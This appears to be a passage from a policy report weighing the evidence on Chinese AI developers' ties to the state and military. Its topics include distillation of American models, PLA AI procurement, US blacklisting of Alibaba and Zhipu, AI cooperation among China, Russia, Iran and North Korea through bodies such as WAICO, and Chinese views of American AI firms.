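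Evidence that the companies had divided the work would be much more informative. For example, Moonshot might have collected answers about coding and MiniMax answers about mathematics, and the two might then have exchanged the results. If companies under state direction would do this with probability 0.5 and independent competitors with probability 0.05, then 9 of the 82 situations would remain with direction and about 3 without it. The assessor's belief would rise from 22% to about 74%.

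The answer depends on the invented probabilities, but it is hard to choose ones that would reverse the order of the two findings. The copying would be strong evidence of government direction only if most of these companies would not have copied American models without being told to. That is difficult to believe, partly because Chinese researchers were distilling American models openly. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a paper about selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4.

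### Whether the companies divided the work

Nobody has published evidence that the six companies divided the work, and details in the September advisory suggest that they duplicated it. The agencies listed 12 American models that DeepSeek had used and 18 that Moonshot had used, and at least eight models are on both lists. Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun all collected material to improve their models' coding, which partners with a common plan could have collected once and shared.

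If an assessor were sure that the companies had not divided the work, the same illustrative numbers would lower belief that the copying was directed from 22% to about 13%. The lists do not justify so large a drop, because American companies may have detected only part of the copying and the targets differed somewhat. DeepSeek, for instance, collected material on legal work, which the agencies did not report for Moonshot. Such differences could be signs of a plan, but companies with different products would probably want different data anyway.

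Anthropic reported some links between companies. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, allegedly bought transcripts of Claude's answers from outside vendors, and MiniMax allegedly ran a business that sold access to American models. These links are commercial. If several developers bought the same transcripts, they shared a supplier, as they do with Nvidia. The link would be different in kind if a state institute had collected the answers and divided them among the developers.

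The Jamestown Foundation checked dozens of Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026 for links to the state. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that some researchers studying how to distil Western models had ties to the military, the defence industry or state-owned academies. This shows that parts of the Chinese state are interested in the technique. An interested institution might have asked a company for help, or it might have done its own research because no company was helping it.

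The American agencies may have stronger evidence that they have not published. If they had intercepted an order from a Chinese ministry, they might keep it secret to protect their source. Their silence therefore does not rule out that the Chinese government directed the copying, but it gives other governments no reason to believe that it did.

In November, American pressure gave the companies a reason to pool their resources. Safeguards against distillation were slowing Zhipu, and a new US rule threatened Moonshot's access to computing power abroad. Zhipu released an improved version of an existing smaller model. Moonshot looked for computers to rent in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. As far as anyone has reported, each company worked on its own problem, and neither had offered the other data or chips.

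## Who supplies AI to the Chinese military

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy AI and publish many of the contracts. Most of the sellers are companies that few foreigners have heard of. The Kimi user with probable military ties is not evidence that Moonshot supplies the PLA, because anyone can use a chatbot.

### How military-civil fusion works

The PLA looks for AI outside the state arms industry under the policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to move technology and suppliers between the civilian economy and the military. An older policy worked mainly in one direction, from the military to the civilian economy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and according to Remler, Beijing made it a national priority in 2017. The State Council's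 AI plan of the same year called for military and civilian researchers to share technology with each other.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) says the Chinese government wants military-civil fusion to help the PLA draw on civilian technology and to put pressure on inefficient state arms groups through competition from outside bidders. Officials have used the term less often in public in recent years, for unclear reasons, but their goals for the defence industry seem not to have changed.

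The Chinese military buys much of its AI through tenders. A PLA unit publishes a request, companies and universities bid, and the unit announces the winner and often the price. Bidders have ordinary commercial reasons to take part. Registered suppliers can get subsidies, and a firm that does well on a small public contract may go on to win secret ones, which can pay better than civilian sales.

At least 3,789 organisations bid for the PLA's AI work in 2023 and 2024, so the PLA may seldom need to find out whether a company could refuse it. A company that wins a contract is coordinating with the military on that project, though it may only want the money.

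### Four ways to use a developer's AI

The PLA could be using a developer's AI in any of four ways, and people often describe all of them as the developer "aiding the military".

- It downloads an open-weight model. The developer may not know and cannot stop it.
- It buys from a reseller that has built the model into a larger system. The developer may earn nothing from the sale.
- It contracts with the developer, which then knows who the customer is and has agreed to serve it.
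- It directs the developer's research, by ordering or commissioning work that the developer would not otherwise do.

An estimate of what the PLA can do should count all four, because a downloaded model works as well as a purchased one. But only a contract or direction is evidence that the developer and the military act together.

McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a PLA laboratory issued a tender in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. It wanted them for research on infrared and electromagnetic signatures. The DeepSeek model was probably the one that DeepSeek made by retraining Llama, an open model from Meta, so the laboratory most likely wanted the products of two American companies as well as two Chinese ones. The tender is not evidence that any of the four was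 working for the PLA.

### Who won the contracts

McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. They defined AI broadly enough to include drones, logistics systems and virtual-reality trainers as well as language models. The notices named 1,560 winners, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts.

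Suppliers were classified by what they reported about themselves. Companies that reported state ownership counted as state-owned enterprises, universities and institutes as research institutions, and companies that reported no state ownership as "nontraditional vendors".

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Total known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
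| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The figure of about 410 is an estimate from the average contract value and the share of contracts with no published price.

Nontraditional vendors won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of their known value. State-owned enterprises won about a quarter of the contracts and 63% of the known value. A writer could use the same data to claim either that private companies are arming the PLA or that the old state groups still dominate. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned enterprise. The speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital won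 20, the most of any nontraditional vendor.

Nontraditional vendors are also less private than the term implies. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, counts as one because it does not report state ownership. But its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of these vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

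Companies like these were already supplying the PLA by 2021, when CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* found that most of its AI equipment suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. The growth in their number fits the aims of military-civil fusion, but China's private technology industry was growing quickly anyway, and some of its companies would probably have tried to sell to the military without the policy. McFaul and colleagues do not claim to know how much the policy contributed.

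The best public evidence of the PLA commissioning research concerns universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which answers to the education ministry, not the military, won 15 contracts. One was for research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes a news report that others involved tracking fast-moving targets and quickly generating designs for underwater drones. The PLA specified the problems and paid for the work, which amounts to directing the projects, though not the whole university.

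### What secret contracts would hide

The public notices that listed prices totaled $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The notices exclude classified contracts. State groups have historically won nearly all the contracts for major weapons, usually without competition, so the notices probably overstate nontraditional vendors' share of all military AI. But secrecy could also hide work by a leading AI developer, which the PLA would have more reason to conceal than an order for drone simulators.

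Some gaps in the data are unrelated to secrecy. McFaul and colleagues did not classify organisations that won only one contract, and these organisations received more than two-fifths of all the contracts. The data also stop in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so they are almost useless for judging DeepSeek. They are slightly more useful for judging Alibaba. Only five of the 331 repeat suppliers with a known location were headquartered in Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province, although a subsidiary could have bid from elsewhere.

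### What the PLA has asked for since

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 for AI to help with command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick reported on newer requests that named models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek.

Some of these requests were for office work, such as translating and drafting documents. Others were closer to combat. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and another was for a model to use in propaganda and "psychological attack".

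These requests are good evidence that parts of the PLA want commercial language models, but they are weaker evidence than award notices, because a unit may ask for a system that nobody delivers or that doesn't work. McFaul and Bresnick also write that, as far as they know, commercial laboratories, not the government, are building China's most capable models. The PLA therefore depends on companies for the best AI, but it can get open-weight models without their cooperation.

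### DeepSeek and the tenders that name it

In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said this support went beyond the PLA's use of open models, and that more than 150 procurement records mentioned the company. A count of mentions cannot prove the direct cooperation the official alleged. Reuters could not verify the records, and DeepSeek did not respond.

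Two investigations that October mainly found evidence of resellers. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts to build them. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a company in Shanxi that sells computers based on Huawei chips and has clearance for classified projects. In an article carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It could not verify all of Jamestown's documents. DeepSeek again did not reply.

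Neither investigation identified DeepSeek as the seller. 100 Trust could install a DeepSeek model without asking the company's permission, because DeepSeek had published R1 under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. DeepSeek might still have helped with the installation, and a reseller's contract would not necessarily mention that help.

Military researchers also disagreed about how useful the models were. Some praised DeepSeek for needing little computing power. Jamestown cites experts at an army artillery academy who thought that R1 was too large for small drones and that V3 sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The PLA appears to have been testing a product that somebody else designed. If it had directed DeepSeek's research, it would probably have asked for a model that fitted its drones.

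In 2025, the House select committee on China made a different charge, that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a "Chinese military company", according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The company was China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms carrier with about a billion customers. The connection is a reason to worry about where the data goes, particularly since Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work. But it is not evidence that DeepSeek supplies the PLA, because nearly any Chinese internet company might send traffic through China Mobile.

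PLA units and their resellers have sought to use DeepSeek's models. The US official alleged that DeepSeek itself was helping them, but nobody has published a contract between DeepSeek and the PLA or an order directing the company's research.

### The White House memo on Alibaba

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the White House had accused Alibaba, in a national security memo, of giving technical support to Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States. The memo included declassified top-secret intelligence, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*. The White House also accused Alibaba of giving the Chinese authorities and the PLA customers' IP addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records, according to Channels TV's *Alibaba Denies Report It Helps China's Military Target US*.

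If true, the claim about technical support would mean that Alibaba was working with the military. The claim about customer data would not by itself show this, because the law can force a company to hand over records even if it doesn't supply the military.

Outsiders could not test either claim. The newspaper did not publish the full memo and could not verify its contents. Its report did not specify the operations or the targets. MEXC's *Alibaba is helping Chinese military to target U.S., White House memo claims*, a repost of a CNBC article, adds that the White House did not respond to requests for comment. Alibaba called the assertions "completely false". Declassified intelligence may be better evidence than any tender, but readers who see only a summary have to trust the officials who chose what to release.

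### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

In June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of "Chinese military companies". Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) explains that Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to update the list every year through 2030. A company can qualify if the Chinese military owns or controls it, or if the Pentagon judges it to be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Under the law, contributors include companies affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

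The Pentagon gave that affiliation as its reason for listing Alibaba, according to OPB's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* (2026). The ministry has military connections, since it oversees seven universities that do a great deal of weapons research. But it also regulates civilian telecoms and software, so a large technology company could be affiliated with it and sell nothing to the PLA. Legislators had made a more specific argument for listing the drug-services company WuXi AppTec. In a December 2025 letter, published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), they wrote that the company's management committee had included representatives of two military medical institutions.

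The June update added 65 names (17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries) and removed ten, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). WuXi AppTec, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD joined Alibaba on the list, which now has 188 entries. The Pentagon had posted a version naming Alibaba, Baidu and BYD on 13 February and withdrawn it within minutes, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026). The Pentagon gave no reason, but President Trump was then expecting to visit Beijing in April. If diplomacy caused the delay, the listing date does not show when the Pentagon had its evidence.

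The well-known companies on the Pentagon's list and the winners of PLA tenders are largely different companies. In September 2025, McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data were not under US sanctions. The list could therefore give foreign readers a poor idea of who usually sells AI to the PLA.

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in June 2026, soon after the listing. According to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), it argued that the listing had "no basis in fact or law", that nobody on its independent board had a military affiliation, and that it built its products for shops, logistics and office technology. These arguments don't rule out military use, because office products can still be useful to an army, and the PLA laboratory that wanted Qwen-32B could have downloaded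 it without anyone at Alibaba knowing.

On 26 October a federal judge barred the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba. Alibaba stayed on the list, although some headlines called the ruling a victory over the Pentagon. The judge declined to overturn the listing before examining the evidence behind it, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026).

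Even if the Pentagon wins, the judgment may not settle what Alibaba does for the military, because a judge asks whether officials had a reasonable basis for their decision and need not agree with it. In an earlier case, a district court upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI under this standard. The law firm White & Case reports that the court found the Pentagon's reasoning imperfect in parts but supported by enough evidence. DJI appealed and made some progress in August 2026. Tencent, listed in 2025, has also been seeking removal.

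### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

The November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China has an annex titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force". The force is one of three that the PLA created in 2024 under the direct control of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Their combined work includes intelligence, electronic countermeasures, cyber attack and defence, and psychological warfare, according to the Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025).

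The Cyberspace Force has reason to want Zhipu's models. In the report's foreword, the committee chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. But these findings are only about the model's abilities. Because its weights are public, the Cyberspace Force or any other country's military could use it without dealing with Zhipu.

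In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, accusing it of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. The department published a short statement of its reasons but no contracts. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

American officials and Zhipu could be describing the same conduct if the officials count any research that the PLA finds useful, while Zhipu counts only work it does for the PLA. Procurement records could help settle the matter, though some would be stronger evidence than others. A request from the Cyberspace Force for one of Zhipu's models would show only that the force wanted it. An award notice naming Zhipu as the seller would show that the company had agreed to supply it, and a contract to train a model to the force's specifications would be evidence that the military was directing some of Zhipu's research.

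## Whether China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cooperate on AI

Other armies might want Chinese AI as much as the PLA does. American officials often group China with Russia, Iran and North Korea, and some writers call the four an axis. If the four shared AI, export controls would achieve little unless they covered all of them, and Russia would soon have any advance that China made.

### How the American judgement changed

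Every March the US intelligence agencies, overseen by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), publish an assessment of threats. The 2025 edition, ODNI's *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025), has a whole section on "adversarial cooperation" among the four countries. A year later the agencies covered the subject mostly in one paragraph, and wrote that the concept of "adversary alignment" "overstates the depth of cooperation that is currently occurring" (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026).

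| | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of cooperation | Growing more rapidly in recent years, but uneven | Selective and limited |
| Form | Primarily bilateral | Primarily bilateral |
| What holds it back | Fear of escalation and of confronting the United States, and some divergent interests | Enduring divergent interests, and concern about confronting the United States |
| Risk of a wider war | Conflict with one country is more likely to draw in another | Not mentioned in the passage |

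The two editions differ less than that sentence suggests. Both describe much the same exchanges: China sells Russia goods that Russian arms factories need, Iran has given Russia military support, and North Korea has sent Russia munitions and more than 11,000 troops. The agencies mainly changed their emphasis and rejected a label close to their own phrase from 2025, "this alignment".

The agencies did not explain why. By March 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, which gave them a reason to reconsider how much China, Russia and North Korea would do for a partner. U.S. relations with China had also improved. The agencies cited an agreement that President Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan in October 2025 as an example of shared interests, and the administration may have wanted milder wording for that reason. Outsiders cannot tell how much either consideration mattered.

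Most of the military examples in both editions involve Russia. China, Russia and Iran have held naval exercises together, but neither passage gives an example of all four countries planning anything jointly, or of Iran and North Korea working together.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line against all four, sees more unity than the intelligence agencies do. Its *‘Increasing Fortitude’* (2025) summarised the 2025 assessment under a heading about an "Axis of Aggressors" working together, although the agencies had called the cooperation uneven and mostly bilateral. FDD's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026) praised the new edition's attention to the "Axis of Aggressors" but argued that it underestimated the threat. The faults it listed concerned cyber operations, Taiwan and Europe.

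There is a good argument for considering the four countries together, because the help that China, Iran and North Korea give Russia adds up whether or not they have a common plan. A Russian commander can use Iranian-designed drones, North Korean shells and Chinese components in the same attack even if the three governments never discuss it, so Ukraine has to plan for the combined effect. But the word "axis" is a poor guide to what each country would give up for the others, which matters a great deal for scarce goods such as AI chips.

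Neither passage mentions AI, and the agencies named only China as a competitor in their 2026 chapter on AI. So either version of the official judgement helps little in deciding whether the four countries cooperate on AI.

### What Russia wants from China

Countries can share AI in ways that require very different amounts of trust. A company can sell chips or finished systems abroad, and a developer can publish a model that foreigners download. Researchers in two countries can also build a system together, or two armies can use the same system in training or combat. Rivals regularly trade chips and download each other's models, as Chinese and American companies do, so joint development and joint military use are much better evidence of a bloc.

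President Vladimir Putin instructed Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that makes Russia's GigaChat models, to work on AI with China and other members of the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to Bryanski's *Russia’s Sberbank plans joint AI research with China as DeepSeek leaps forward*. In early 2025 Alexander Vedyakhin, the bank's first deputy chief executive, told Bryanski that Sberbank planned joint projects with Chinese researchers, but did not say which ones. Putin's order is a clear case of a government directing its own developer, but it does not show that anyone in China had agreed to take part.

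Sberbank most urgently needs chips, because sanctions keep it from buying Nvidia's. Sberbank and another Russian bank, T-Bank, began testing Chinese AI chips in September 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Греф заявил о планах использовать китайские чипы для GigaChat* (2026). Eight months later Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, in China during a visit by Putin, said the bank was not yet using Chinese chips for GigaChat but hoped to do so gradually. Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were also rushing to order Huawei's Ascend chips. The leaked DeepSeek transcript, if genuine, suggests that even China's most famous developer cannot get enough of them.

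It would be strong evidence of a bloc if Beijing had reserved chips for Sberbank while Chinese developers went short, because China would be holding back its own AI industry to help Russia's. Gref's other remarks suggest that it has not. According to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей* (2026), he told a technology conference in 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, mainly for lack of computing power, and that he feared the gap would last. Gref may have had his own reasons to stress the shortage, since it excuses Sberbank's lag and supports requests for money. The bank still released a new model, GigaChat 4, in November, which CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) says can handle complex, multi-step tasks.

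VTB, another large state-controlled bank, started testing Chinese chips in April 2026 and uses them at an AI centre it is developing in China, according to RB.ru's *Греф заявил о планах Сбера перейти на китайские чипы для GigaChat*. VTB said it was using them there because equipment was hard to test and get delivered in Russia. The arrangement makes VTB a customer of Chinese suppliers and gives Chinese officials more power over the bank's computers than they would have if the machines were in Moscow.

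### Russia's insurance against China

At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Vedyakhin described three areas in which talks with China had led to concrete projects. AI Alliance's *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI* (2026), from a Russian industry group whose supervisory board he chairs, lists them:

- joint degree programmes for AI engineers
- common approaches to standards for the accountability and security of AI systems
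- technology for cybersecurity and smart cities

The work on standards could matter for years, because companies can sell more easily in a country whose rules match those at home. But China can do all of this without sharing its best models or how it trains them, and Vedyakhin's list did not include a joint model.

Beijing was then reported to be considering limits on foreign access to its models. In AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026), Vedyakhin said that this prospect confirmed the decision of Russian companies to build models independently of foreign suppliers. He expected China to regulate access more, but not to cut Russia off completely. His caution is reasonable, given that Moscow withdrew its own experts from China within weeks in 1960. Although he also had a Russian product to promote, he was an executive whom Putin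 had told to cooperate with China, and he was publicly treating dependence on China as a risk.

Russian independence has limits. Vedyakhin cited T-Bank's open models, T-Lite and T-Pro, as evidence of it, but T-Bank states in its published descriptions that it built them on Alibaba's Qwen. Beijing cannot take back weights T-Bank has already downloaded, though it could withhold later versions. Downloading open models is the best-documented way Chinese AI reaches Russia, and it needed no agreement between the two governments because Alibaba published Qwen for anyone to use, including American companies.

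Less is known about cooperation on military AI. Officials from the two foreign ministries met in Beijing in February 2024 to discuss its use and said that their positions were close. This diplomatic coordination may help the two countries resist new rules on autonomous weapons. Bryanski writes that they have long talked about working together on military applications, but that outsiders know little about how far this has gone.

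Battlefield evidence mostly points to trade rather than joint development. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that uses AI to find targets, contained a small Chinese-made computer with a module from the American company Nvidia. The Chinese computer doesn't prove that China helped design the drone, any more than the Nvidia module proves that the United States did.

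### Iran and North Korea

There is less public evidence on Iran and North Korea, and it is harder to interpret. Both governments hide their military research, and sanctions give their suppliers a strong reason to keep deals secret, so a lack of published contracts does not show that no contracts exist.

China's clearest AI-related link with Iran is the sale of surveillance technology. In December 2022 the US Commerce Department put Tiandy, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, on the Entity List, partly for helping Iran's Revolutionary Guards obtain American-made goods. A company can do that for money, whether or not its government encourages it.

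Iran and Russia have cooperated more closely, but mainly on weapons that did not originally use AI. Iran supplied Russia with Shahed attack drones and helped it start making them. Early versions flew to coordinates entered before launch. In 2025 Ukrainian officials reported finding a version with an Nvidia module for processing images. Wreckage can show which parts a drone contained, but not whether Iranian and Russian engineers wrote its software together. ODNI reported in 2025 that Moscow had offered Tehran help with weapons, intelligence and cyber capabilities in exchange for drones and other military supplies. That help could include AI, although ODNI did not say so.

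Russia and North Korea promised in their June 2024 partnership treaty to do joint research on AI, along with space, biology and peaceful nuclear energy. Governments often put long lists like this in treaties, so a named project with a budget would be much stronger evidence of cooperation. In a 2024 study for the website 38 North, Hyuk Kim found that some North Korean AI researchers had worked with foreign scholars, including scholars in China.

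In March 2025 North Korean state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones. The reports did not mention foreign help, but a government that stresses self-reliance so heavily would probably not admit to any. North Korean troops also gained combat experience and equipment by fighting for Russia. The U.S. Intelligence Community thought the value of this would depend on how well the country's forces absorbed the lessons.

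Hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have all used models made by OpenAI, an American company. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five groups, two linked to China and one to each of the other three countries. The groups had used the models for tasks such as translation, writing code and drafting deceptive emails. The companies described five separate sets of activity, and the groups appear to have acted independently, since any hacker would find a chatbot useful for such work.

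### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also set up an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, at a ceremony attended by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aim as international cooperation to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. According to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), WAICO had 38 members by August and a doctrine of "digital sovereignty", which China had submitted to the UN.

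Russia was a founding signatory. Iran signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua and Fudan do not name North Korea as a member, but neither lists all 38.

At least three of the four supposed axis members therefore belong to WAICO, but so do many countries not usually counted as part of an axis. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Brazil, Serbia and ten African states among the founders, as well as Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Vietnam and Georgia signed on the same day as Iran. Vietnam disputes China's claims in the South China Sea, and Georgia broke off diplomatic relations with Russia after their 2008 war, so neither is likely to have joined to follow Beijing and Moscow.

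Some of China's and Russia's usual partners did not join the organisation founded the day before Shanghai's AI conference opened. In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a September 2026 column for *Kommersant*, Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, counts seven of the eleven BRICS countries as members. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had not joined. When the BRICS leaders met in Delhi that month, they welcomed the conference in their declaration but did not mention the organisation.

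WAICO's rules give China no veto. Each member has one vote on the council, which tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of the membership must attend. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, calculates that as few as 13 of the original 29 members could carry a decision, though rounding up at each step gives 14. With 38 members, 26 must attend and 18 of those must agree, if all of them vote. A well-organised minority could therefore win, but China would have to persuade quite a few governments each time.

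China can influence the organisation more through funding and staff than through its vote. Sytnik notes that the agreement does not limit how much of WAICO's money can come from one donor and creates no permanent body of independent experts, although members intend to align technical standards. If Chinese companies and ministries pay for most of the projects and send most of the engineers, poorer members may adopt Chinese standards without a vote. The Business Times' *Waico* likewise argues that the organisation could shape how countries use AI without formal authority over them.

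China is offering members practical benefits, including 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 of them. A government could accept these without sharing any of Beijing's aims towards the United States. Sytnik adds that the agreement covers only civilian AI. Membership is therefore very weak evidence of military cooperation, although a trained engineer could later work for an army.

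Russia's stated reasons for joining WAICO were partly commercial. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said membership would help promote Russian products abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации* (2026), but Chinese developers want many of the same customers. Sytnik advised Moscow to treat WAICO as one channel among several and to keep talking to other leaders in AI.

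Members have been slow to ratify the agreement they signed. China was the first of the 38 to do so, in early November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации* (2026).

Kazakhstan's choices are the best evidence on whether joining WAICO means taking a side. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, and three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that both of the country's national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s and that its two main language models are based on weights from Meta. Kazakhstan's president still sat beside Xi at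 the opening of the Shanghai conference. If WAICO were an AI bloc, China would probably have objected to a founding member that relied so heavily on China's main rival.

The US State Department drafted a letter warning 35 countries that they could not stay in Pax Silica if they also joined a competing initiative, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, which retells a Reuters report. WAICO's agreement does not ban members from joining rival initiatives. Easy entry helps China, because each new member makes WAICO look more like a world organisation. But because a government can join without giving anything up, its membership does not show that it would side with China when that required a sacrifice.

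## The United States as seen from Beijing and Europe

Chinese officials have to judge whether American AI companies and Washington are acting together to hold China back, just as American officials have to judge whether Chinese developers and Beijing are acting together. American companies train the world's strongest models, sell some of them to the Pentagon and turn Chinese customers away. European governments rely on the same companies for AI and cloud computing, and have to judge what Washington could make those companies do.

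### What Chinese officials say

On 9 September 2026, the day after three US agencies published their advisory on distillation, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "binding the interests of individual companies and capital to national security", according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry also objected to the geographic restrictions in American AI companies' user agreements, and suggested that the US government had made its allegations to help the companies justify these restrictions.

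Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more careful in an article published four days later. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China. Chen also warned that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to impose technology controls and monopolise standards, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). These claims concern what American models can do and what a government might want, and both could be true even if the developers take no orders. An American could cite the same article as evidence of a Chinese bloc, because in Cowhig's (2026) translation Chen urges officials to use China's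 ability to mobilise resources nationwide.

The ministry had earlier warned Chinese users about "relay platforms", which resell access to Chinese and foreign models. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* (2026) compares this warning to American ones about DeepSeek. But according to Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks*, the ministry was mainly worried that the resellers would leak or sell data. The US Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek, by contrast, relied partly on what Beijing could compel a company to do.

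Chinese state media have been quicker to see a coordinated American plan. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development and continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei did want to preserve America's lead, as the newspaper said, but President Trump dismissed a slowdown the next day and had already agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

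Beijing distinguishes American companies from their government when that helps its argument. In January 2025 a Foreign Ministry spokesman opposed the Biden administration's new limits on AI exports and noted that many American technology companies opposed them too, according to SHINE's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*.

### Chinese scholars on Silicon Valley

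Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University, describes a "tech-security complex" in which government and corporate power are fusing. In *Silicon soldiers of fortune*, Zhao (2025) gives the example of the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together technology executives and members of Congress. Its founder, Jacob Helberg, called it "a coalition to win the second Cold War with China", and Trump later chose Helberg for a senior post at the State Department. The appointment is good evidence that some investors and officials share a goal, but weak evidence about the goals of companies that stayed away from the forum.

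In *Rise of “Silicon Valley Right” Reshaping Tech Landscape* (2026), Zhang Monan, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, argues that technology investors have gained control of US federal power and are pushing for "military-civil integration", nearly the same phrase that Americans use for China's policy. Zhang's claim that companies have captured the state reverses what American writers usually say about China, where they see the state controlling the companies. Evidence for capture would include policies that companies drafted and cases where officials gave way when companies objected.

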